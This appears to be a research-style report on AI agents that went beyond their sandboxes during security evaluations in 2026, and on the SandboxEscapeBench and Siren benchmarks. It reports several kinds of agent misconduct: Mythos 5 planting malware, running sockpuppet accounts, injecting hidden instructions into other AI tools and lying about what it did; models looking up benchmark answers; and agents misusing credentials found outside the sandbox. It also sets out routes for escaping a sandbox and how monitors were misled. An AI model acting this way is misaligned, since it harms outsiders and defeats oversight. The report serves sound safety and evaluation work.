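Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had attacked a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, exploited a basic flaw and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular describes what appears to be the same test. The agent plays a dishonest employee trying to steal data from a medium-sized company, and its instructions give the company's name and internal addresses. In almost every run, the agent stayed at those addresses.

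Meta followed on 5 August, when a spokesperson said that a model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service during a test by Irregular (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Meta did not name the model, but a letter to Meta from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.1.

Irregular says all these disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic writes that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Both can be right only if Irregular counts scenarios differently, and neither company has published enough to check. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked whether other clients were affected. Irregular declined to give details while it was still investigating.

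Frontier Security, an American startup, was measuring the defensive skills of Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI has released for anyone to download, in a sandbox built with Inspect. According to Ticong (2026), in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*, the model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official files and searched them for the solutions, but did not attack anyone. The testers, not Moonshot, made the case public.

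Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said the episode suggested that Kimi lacked internal guardrails. That goes further than the evidence, since Frontier allowed the traffic by accident and models from other companies have also looked for answers outside their tasks. The case does show that an open connection can spoil a measurement without hurting any outsider, because a score from that run would have credited Kimi with solving a problem whose answer it had looked up.

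### Misconfiguration, misunderstanding or realism

The people involved explain the open connections in different ways. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave the latest explanation for its tests at a Bloomberg event in November, attributing their internet access to a setup error, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

| Who | Why the connection was open |
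|---|---|
| Anthropic, July | a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and a misconfiguration that neither side knew about |
| OpenAI, August | a misconfigured test environment |
| Meta, quoted by Hamit | a misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Irregular | access made available unintentionally, though some tests need controlled access to be realistic |
| Irregular's chief executive, in EconoTimes | nobody configured the isolation controls for these tests |
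| Frontier Security, in Ticong | network settings that Frontier had not meant to allow |
| UK AI Security Institute | a deliberate choice, so that agents could download tools |

The incident could have involved both a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding. Anthropic wrote the sentence telling the model it had no internet access, but the machines, which Irregular ran, were connected. If Irregular offers tests both with and without a connection, the two firms could easily have had different versions in mind, and the isolation controls would then have stayed off because nobody had asked for them. Irregular's list of lessons supports this reading, since it begins with a plan to agree each test's setup with the customer in writing. But neither company has published the instructions they exchanged.

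A technician can fix a wrong setting, and Lahav says Irregular did so the same day. But if two organisations each assume the other has closed the network, the same thing can happen in the next test with different settings.

### The UK institute's test

UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to break into. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine. The institute had turned off the model developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access. The prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI, but did not cover how the agents could use the internet.

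Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words connected with its task, found an unrelated open-source project and proposed a change that contained malware. It then created fake accounts to vouch for the change, emailed the maintainers under invented names and planted hidden instructions for their AI coding tools. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly gained access to, and warned that it was malware. The agent denied this. According to a summary of its reasoning in the institute's technical report, quoted by Willison, the agent timed a supportive comment from a second account "so it reads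 as independent feedback rather than coordinated". A human maintainer rejected the change.

The agents also affected each other. One left public messages on GitHub that offered cooperation and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents did reuse them. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that the other company's model had left in public. The runs were therefore not independent, and Mythos 5's rate of about one in five partly reflects what earlier agents had left behind. No agent escaped its virtual machine or tried to, but a public website still connected them, much as the package proxy had connected the agents at OpenAI.

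On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, found the malicious code change, and within an hour had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day the institute disabled access to the models for all its users and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. It also worked with GitHub to clear up what the agents had left and notify the people they had contacted.

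The institute responded quickly, but the alert came three days after the activity began and depended on the agent using Tor. Ordinary web traffic to GitHub might have gone unnoticed, because the institute had permitted it and had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation itself. The institute found no resulting harm but admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

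Some of the prompts contained a mistake that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. This resembles ExploitGym, where unsolved tasks dominated the agents' message board. The mistake is only a partial explanation, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

### Facts, and an order not to attack

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it thought the maintainer was a simulated character. The researchers work at the institute and could read the model's full reasoning.

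When an agent's history grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces it with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the malicious code change, added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue from there. Another model simulated the results of the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

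With about four added facts, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with 16 facts. After the researchers added a section instructing it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

So the order had far more effect than the facts did. This agrees with the tests on Opus 4.7, which responded to clues about permission although it already knew that its target was real. It also supports a change that Anthropic made in August, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), under which evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The order still applies if the network turns out to be open, whereas a model that finds the claim to be false has learned nothing about what it is allowed to do. Still, the order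 failed in 12% of samples.

Järviniemi and colleagues also checked the model's reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 inferred, for example, that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they found in the models' answers favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated. Honest mistakes would presumably have favoured the opposite conclusion at least occasionally.

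They then ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of samples, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or fewer.

The low figures for newer Claude models are hard to interpret, because those models suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. The figures for GPT-6 Astra may be too high, because it wrote in 89% of samples that its command results were fabricated and may have attacked more readily as a result. Rates also depend heavily on the scenario. Anthropic's own replication used a test that could be solved only by going out of bounds, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time.

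### The case for an open test

Real attackers can look things up, download tools and rent servers. Irregular argues that a test without these is less realistic, and the institute gave the same reason for its open connection. If a closed test makes a dangerous model look harmless, its developer may release it with weak safeguards, exposing the public to a risk the test was supposed to reveal.

An open test immediately exposes particular people to risk. The open-source maintainer, the security company with the scanner and the owner of the domain name had not agreed to take part, and could not protect themselves against a test they didn't know about. The institute says it had judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Willison was surprised that the institute had no network restrictions at all, but not by the attacks,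 given that it had also switched off the filters.

The argument for an open connection would be stronger if Irregular or the institute reported how much better agents score with the internet than without it. An evaluator could measure this by running the same tasks on a closed network with the usual attack tools already installed. If scores hardly change, the open connection is not worth its risk. If they fall a lot, the evaluator can look at what the agents were fetching and supply that. An open connection can also inflate scores, as it would have done for Kimi K3.

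Realism also covers several different needs. Downloading a tool requires only a copy of the tool. Tricking a programmer into accepting bad code requires a programmer, but an evaluator can recruit one who has agreed to the test. None of the unauthorised actions at the institute was necessary to complete the range.

### Four designs between open and closed

An evaluator can build a private replica of a package registry or code-hosting site inside the test network. Mythos 5's package would then have infected only the simulated company. But models may notice the replica. Mythos 5 was checking the certificates that prove a website's identity, and in one simulated scenario it reasoned that no test range could have GitHub's real one. A replica with a home-made certificate would fail that check. Detection matters a great deal in a test of conduct but less in a test of hacking skill, because the evaluator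 wants to see maximum skill and a model that believes its target is fake will probably attack it with fewer inhibitions.

*Approved destinations.* A download-only allowlist like METR's would have let the institute's agents download the tools they needed, while stopping the code change, the fake accounts and the messages between agents. But the list has to suit the test. Paganini (2026), in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark*, reports that most other sites were blocked when Kimi K3 reached GitHub, where the answers were. The approved service must also be unable to pass requests on, as OpenAI learned from its package proxy.

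Live supervision has to block an action before it happens. The PyPI package was online for about an hour, so a person who took that long to react would have been too late. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks actions during evaluations. When it detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it stops the command, ends the task and alerts a human.

Irregular points out that an agent in a hacking test behaves suspiciously all the time, so existing monitors flag its legitimate attacks. Monitors that read the model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried new ones on its old incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's explanations that the environment was simulated. A rule that blocks connections leaving the test network avoids both problems because it doesn't require judging the agent's intent. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) recommends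 keeping enough network records and transcripts during a run to identify such violations promptly.

*Checking the connection before a run.* This takes the least effort of the four. A script inside the sandbox tries to connect to the outside world, and the harness does not start if the script succeeds. This check would probably have prevented Irregular's incidents. The script has to try more than one address, because in Frontier's sandbox a script that tried only one random website could have found it blocked and missed that GitHub was reachable.

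Invented company names also need checking. Irregular had searched for existing companies with its invented name but missed a little-known domain. It now plans to repeat the search continually because people register new domains all the time. Evaluators could avoid the search by using an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it, but an agent would immediately see that the name was artificial. They could also buy the domain themselves.

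| Design | Irregular's tests | Kimi K3 | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica services on a closed network | prevents the harm | prevents it, if the replica lacks the answers | prevents the harm |
| Approved destinations, downloads only | prevents the harm | fails if GitHub is on the list | prevents most of it |
| Live blocking by destination | prevents the harm | same weakness as the list | prevents it only if some destinations are off limits |
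| Connection check before the run | prevents the harm | works if it tries GitHub | no effect, as access was intended |

These controls cost little compared with the evaluations, and evaluators can combine them. Anthropic now asks outside testers of its pre-release models to start from a sealed sandbox connected only to the model, and to check that it is sealed before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each task can be solved. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access as an exception if it and the tester can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its limits. The institute is making similar changes. It will require a justification for internet access, and it is building finer network controls, live monitoring and a check that tasks can be solved.

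### Who is responsible

Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Meta's first statement named Irregular as the source of the error. Two days later, Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta and focused more on Meta's part, including its sandboxing, its detection of unusual activity and how it authorises tests with weakened safeguards. That emphasis seems right, because a developer decides which model to hand over and which filters to turn off, and can refuse to hand it over until it has seen proof that the network is closed.

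The makers of evaluation software also bear some responsibility, though less. Frontier Security called the Kimi K3 episode a sandbox leak in an environment built with Inspect. The UK institute, which publishes Inspect, rejected this as "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said that users must configure the tool themselves. Its published guidance is detailed, but Inspect's Docker setup can restore internet access without a warning, and a maker of safety tools can be expected to reduce such hazards.

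Outside scrutiny has so far depended on the companies' consent. METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for an initial eight weeks and gives it access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. METR is also due to review the institute's incident. Martin notes that questions of legal liability and disclosure remain open.

In the European Union, the answer depends partly on the AI Act. The European Commission enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Developers can argue that Irregular's tests were exempt because everyone involved meant them to be simulations. The opposing argument is that the agents attacked real businesses, and that a test's actual conditions should matter more than the planned ones.

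The Act defines real-world testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data. This helps the developers, because nobody set out to test Claude on the company with the shared name. The exemption is harder to invoke when an evaluator deliberately connects the agent to the internet, and it doesn't apply to a model already on sale. It also leaves other laws in force, so a company whose database an agent copied could still rely on data-protection law. Computer-crime law would be less useful because it generally requires intent.

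## Two experiments: can models leave a sandbox, and do they try?

Two studies from 2026 planted weaknesses in sandboxes and counted what agents did with them, whereas people investigating that year's July and August incidents had to work backwards from whatever the agents had happened to do. Marchand and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and AISI, published SandboxEscapeBench in March and have since updated it. It tests whether agents can escape when told to. Siren, which Anthropic published in November, tests whether agents given routine work leave the sandbox without permission.

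As a simplification, the chance that an agent escapes during a run is

w × a × c

where w is the chance that the sandbox has a usable weakness, a is the chance that the agent can exploit the weakness if it tries, and c is the chance that it tries. In SandboxEscapeBench every sandbox has a weakness and every agent has orders to escape, so w is 1, c should be close to 1, and the score estimates a. In Siren w is also 1, but the weaknesses are so easy to find that a is close to 1 too, and the score estimates c. Neither study measures w for anyone's real sandboxes. An evaluator who configures and updates sandboxes well can keep it low whatever the other two numbers are.

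### A container inside a virtual machine

Each run of SandboxEscapeBench puts the agent in a container inside a virtual machine. A file on the virtual machine, not visible from inside the container, holds a secret string. The agent proves that it escaped by submitting the string.

The scorer accepts only the exact string, which matters because some models make one up. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong strings per run and falsely claimed success in 87% of the runs it failed.

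Marchand and colleagues tell the agent in the prompt that it is helping an ethical security company, that it is in a container and that it has to reach the host. They don't reveal the weakness. The agent can run any shell command, usually as root, and has open internet access but no search tool. The virtual machine contains an agent that breaks out of the container, but it doesn't restrict internet access. After the incidents of that summer, anyone rerunning the benchmark should probably block that access, even if agents that rely on downloading public attack code then score lower.

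Each of the 18 tasks contains a known weakness at one of three layers:

- *Orchestration* (four tasks) is the software that manages containers across many machines. In one task, an account has more power over the cluster than it needs.
- *Runtime* (eight tasks) covers the software that starts containers and the settings it applies. Some containers have excessive privileges or access to Docker's management interface, the mistake that let o1 out in 2024.
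- *Kernel* (six tasks) consists mostly of old flaws in Linux that anyone who updates the host has long since fixed.

Marchand and colleagues wrote a working solution for every task, so the benchmark avoids the impossible tasks that were a problem in ExploitGym. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the institute also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

### Success by difficulty

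A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, mainly by how long a professional would need. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two raters differed by more than two points on any task. Nine models then attempted each task five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Kind of weakness | Time for a professional | Successful runs by Claude Opus 4.5 |
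|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6 | wrong settings, excessive privileges | up to 30 minutes | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 7 | unusual privileges, published flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4 and 5 | 5 | published flaws that take several stages or deep knowledge of the kernel | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0 of 25 |

The counts in the last column follow from the rates Marchand and colleagues published: 49% overall, 40% at level 3 and 0% at levels 4 and 5. GPT-5 did about as well, at 50% overall. Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 18% and the open model GPT-OSS-120B at 16%.

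Opus 4.5 escaped the sandbox every time on the easiest tasks. These tasks are the most worrying for evaluators because they reproduce mistakes that people make. AISI writes that such mistakes can easily arise in improvised harnesses and fast-moving agent prototypes.

Five runs are too few to say much about any single task. If a model fails all five, its true success rate could still be as high as 43% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Pooling the tasks at one level narrows the interval. Zero successes in 25 runs rules out an average rate above roughly 13% for levels 4 and 5, at least with that budget.

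### Why Opus 4.5 has two scores

Marchand and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 succeeded in 44 of 90 runs, a rate of 0.49. They also give a figure of 56% for the model.

They describe the second figure as a share of "samples", their word for runs, but 56% of 90 runs would be 50. The figure does match 10 of 18 tasks, and it appears next to one for Claude Mythos Preview that counts every task the model solved at least once. So it is almost certainly the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved in at least one of five tries.

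The gap between the two measures can be large. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in five is

1 − (1 − p)^5

A model that succeeds in 20% of its runs on every task would solve about 67% of the tasks at least once in five runs each. The share of successful runs better predicts what one agent will do. An evaluator who starts thousands of agents in identical sandboxes should look at the share of tasks solved at least once, since one success may be enough to cause an incident.

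### Longer runs, hints and refusals

On average across many different weaknesses, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. But some tasks seem to need a minimum amount of work before anything succeeds, so an agent that fails with 100,000 tokens may well get out with a million. Many runs cost about a dollar, so repeated attempts are cheap.

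Marchand and colleagues also tried telling GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 what the weakness was. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, these hints helped both models a lot, which suggests that they spend most of their early effort finding the weakness. With larger budgets, hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but hardly changed GPT-5's.

The benchmark doesn't measure ability alone, because some models were reluctant to try. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, far below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that newer training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but judging by their transcripts, reluctance seems to be at least part of the cause. GPT-5.2 gave up early in 92% of its failed runs, and in about 46% of all its runs it used refusal language, often asking for proof of authorisation. The same model might score higher if someone found a way around that reluctance.

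### Claude Mythos Preview and the crashed sandboxes

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, four and a half months after releasing Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview solved all 18 tasks at least once, including the five that no earlier model had solved. On Cybench, a general benchmark of hacking skill, scores took about 18 months to rise from 10% to 82%.

The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus 4.5, because the newer models had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original budget. The larger budget explains some of the improvement but can hardly explain all of it, since Claude Opus 4.6 had the same budget and failed more than twice as many runs as Mythos Preview.

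In the long runs, Marchand and colleagues also saw a kind of failure that was new to them, in which agents broke their own sandboxes while trying to escape and could then do nothing more. The table shows how often this happened in failed runs, out of 90 runs per model.

| Model | Failed runs | Of these, sandbox crashed | Typical point of the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 | 16% of the way through |
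| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 | 5% |

Mythos Preview failed only in runs where the sandbox had stopped working, so its 84% success rate is a poor guide to its limits. The plateau in scores on the hard tasks is also a poor guide, since Marchand and colleagues attribute it largely to crashes.

In about a quarter of the crashes, the whole virtual machine stopped responding, usually after an attack on the kernel. In the rest, only the container or the software that runs it broke. Some models kept using tokens long after a crash, trying to tell the evaluators what had happened, guessing at the secret string or declining to continue. Declining to continue made GPT-5.5 look far more prone to refusal than it was.

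Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape, reasoning that in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. This is a reasonable way to measure escape, but it leaves out the harm to anyone else on the machine. Each of their agents had its own virtual machine, but on a shared host a kernel crash would end every other test, and a cap on CPU or memory wouldn't prevent the crash.

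Something similar happened in the sandboxes where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains agents. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes agents searching the platform's files and logs for leftover test answers. After engineers restricted access to those files, an agent tried to get around the restriction with a little-used file-system function, which damaged the file system's records and forced a shutdown. The agent was not trying to break anything and probably did not know that it might.

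### Four routes that nobody had planned

While building the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues read successful runs to check that agents had used the intended weakness, and found four other ways out.

Two of them used default login details. The software that created the virtual machines came with a publicly known password and key, and the container could reach the virtual machine's login service over the network. One model guessed the password and another fetched the key. The developers turned off password logins and gave each virtual machine its own key. Blocking the container's access to the login service would also have worked.

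The other two routes went through the kernel. Marchand and colleagues had chosen old versions of Linux for one particular flaw, but those versions also had other flaws that were easier to exploit. In one case, Opus 4.5 checked the kernel's version, worked out which published flaws applied and exploited an unplanned one, even though the developers had left a ready-made attack on the intended flaw for it to use. The developers then removed the vulnerable feature from one kernel and a privilege from the container in the other task.

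The security specialists who were building this sandbox to study escapes still missed a default password. That is good evidence that w is rarely zero, but four oversights during development don't show how often a finished sandbox has one.

### Well-configured containers and gVisor

Every task contains a weakness that attackers already know how to exploit, and the newest is a flaw from 2024. The scores therefore don't measure an agent's chance of escaping a patched container with sensible settings, and Marchand and colleagues warn against treating them as the risk in a defended production system. They apply even less to gVisor, which replaces the kernel that a third of the tasks attack.

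The benchmark may also understate what agents can do. It tests only known flaws, but the July agents found some unknown ones by themselves. Its agent software is also simple, with no web search and no memory between runs.

The results support Marchand and colleagues' advice that developers treat plain Docker as insufficient by default, since a single wrong setting in a plain container is now enough for a strong model to get out almost every time. The researchers cite the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to use a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

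### How Siren tempts an agent

Darya Kaviani, who helped to build Siren, told Wired that models will keep getting better at finding unknown flaws. Patching will then no longer be enough, and it will matter more whether an agent holds back when it finds a way out of its sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) set out to measure whether agents hold back in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*.

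Each Siren scenario has four parts.

1. *A weakened sandbox.* There are 26, and 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, lists the kinds of isolation they use, which include Linux namespaces, Docker containers, gVisor and virtual machines. Each has a wrong setting or a published flaw that is easy to find.
2. *A routine task*, usually system maintenance. An agent can complete some of these tasks only by leaving the sandbox.
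3. *Bait* outside the sandbox that would help with the task, such as an important file, a password or an imitation of an internet service.
4. *Tempting text*, which urges the agent to search thoroughly, stresses how much is at stake or sets a deadline. It never gives permission to leave.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Anthropic had Claude write and test the tempting text, and AI judges threw out versions that were unrealistic or could be read as permission. The combinations make more than 1,700 scenarios. As in SandboxEscapeBench, the weakened sandbox sits inside a stronger one, but this outer sandbox, unlike that benchmark's, has no internet connection.

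Six Claude models went through the scenarios without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products. No other company's models took part.

### Reaching outside and misusing what is there

Siren counts three behaviors. An agent "reached outside" if it accessed something beyond the sandbox, tried to, or merely looked. It "used" the bait if it then did something with it. "Misaligned use" is use that no reasonable reading of the scenario would allow, and Anthropic worries about it most.

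| Models | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 | 21 to 32% | 0.6 to 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | more often than recent models | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | more often than recent models | 25.8% |

Some news reports confuse how often models left the sandbox with how often they misused what they reached outside it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic Siren* reports that the 5.5 models left the sandbox 0.6 to 1.6% of the time, and the Russian article *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) gives the same figures as the rate of escape attempts. The recent models actually reached outside at least 13 times as often, and they misused what was there in no more than about 8% of the scenarios in which they reached it.

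Which column matters depends on what is outside the sandbox. An agent that looks around a shared folder and goes back to work has done little harm. But if the folder holds a live password, reading it sends it to the model provider as part of the agent's next input, and an evaluator would have to replace the password whatever the agent intended.

In a typical case of misaligned use, the agent reads a password outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that the task allows this. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the researchers take this as a sign that the model puts its task ahead of security. The July agents' transcripts show similar priorities. HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説* reports that when the researchers removed phrases from the scenarios to test their effect,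 wording about searching widely seemed to cause much of the reaching outside the sandbox. A user might easily write such a phrase without meaning that the agent may search anywhere at all.

Anthropic can't fully explain why the newer models do so much better. It had added examples of respecting boundaries to its training data and to some of its reinforcement learning. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that O'Rahilly told Wired this could be a main reason, but Infobae reports that the added examples don't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 used the bait less as it went through reinforcement learning. At OpenAI, agents had probed the surrounding system more during the same kind of training, in which graders had rewarded them for getting around limits, so the effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on what the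 graders reward.

### Rules, a reporting tool and a command filter

Anthropic also tested some simple ways to keep agents inside. The most effective single measure was to describe the sandbox in the model's instructions and add six rules. These include bans on reading the host's files outside the agent's workspace, using passwords unrelated to the task and sending data to unapproved destinations. If the task needs access that the agent lacks, the agent must stop and report the problem.

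| Measure | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| description of the sandbox and six rules | 68 to 96% fewer cases |
| a tool for reporting flaws in the sandbox | 7 to 33 percentage points lower |
| that tool, and another that shows whether an earlier model has reported the flaw | recent models at 1.1 to 10% |
| rules, tools and a filter on commands | 0 to 3.7% of scenarios |

The first two rows use different units, one a relative percentage and the other percentage points. A model that reaches outside in 30% of scenarios would drop to 9.6% with a 68% cut, but only to 23% with a 7-point cut. The 33-point drop must belong to Mythos 5 or 5.1, since none of the recent models started above 32%.

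With the rules in place, the recent models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, but Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still did so in nearly a quarter. The rules cut the rate by at least 68% for every model, so Mythos 5 must have reached outside in roughly 70% of scenarios or more without them. A written rule therefore makes a careless model reach outside much less often but doesn't always stop it, just as an explicit order did not always stop Mythos 5 in the UK institute's experiment.

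The filter is auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent that checks each command against the user's intent before it runs. 杨 reports that with all the measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. The researchers had used Siren to tune the filter, so its results on Siren may overstate how well it works. Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents, But Anthropic Tests How Rogue They* adds that two of the models completed about 9% fewer tasks. Anthropic may have wanted part of that drop, since an agent can finish some Siren tasks only by breaking out.

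None of these measures replaces a sound sandbox. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents says a model's behaviour is not a security control. The reporting tool is arguably the most interesting measure for evaluators, because it could reveal a weakness they didn't know about.

### Models that suspect a test

Models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 67% of the scenarios, and the four recent models all fell between 43% and 67%, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that behaved better also wrote this more often. Anthropic says it can't tell whether suspecting a test made them careful or the same training produced both.

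A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that voiced suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Suppose that Sonnet 5.5 misused the bait at 1.6%, the highest rate reported for recent models, and that every case came from the 33% of scenarios in which it voiced no suspicion. Its rate in those scenarios would be 1.6 ÷ 0.33, or just under 5%, still well below the 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. This reasoning fails if the scenarios that looked genuine to Sonnet 5.5 were also the least tempting, or if the model often suspected a test without writing it down.

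Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model behave better, either. According to the Russian article, O'Rahilly said that in other Anthropic experiments Claude seemed to respect limits more when it thought the situation was real. That fits the summer's incidents, in which models convinced themselves that a real target was simulated and then attacked it. But believing that a target is real doesn't reliably make a model hold back, as Anthropic found when it reran Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real.

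Agents are good at working out where they are, even when evaluators try to make their tests harder to recognise. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an open-source agent called OpenClaw that the institute put in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

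### From Siren's rates to everyday use

Apart from the doubt about suspicion, Siren's rates do not measure how often Claude leaves its sandbox in ordinary use. Every scenario has an easily found opening, bait that helps with the task and, usually, text that encourages the agent to look for it. Most real sessions have none of these, and Anthropic's products add safeguards that the test left out. The rates could also be too low for some settings, such as a hacking test that runs for days on an impossible task.

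They are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and Anthropic now runs Siren on new Claude models before release. Only Claude models have been tested with it, so it doesn't show how they compare with the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic has also looked for weaknesses that nobody planted, by running automatic monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach something outside. It did find that models had used wrong settings, but none of these cases compromised outside systems. Such a review comes closer to measuring w than either experiment, though it can only find weaknesses that an agent happened to use.
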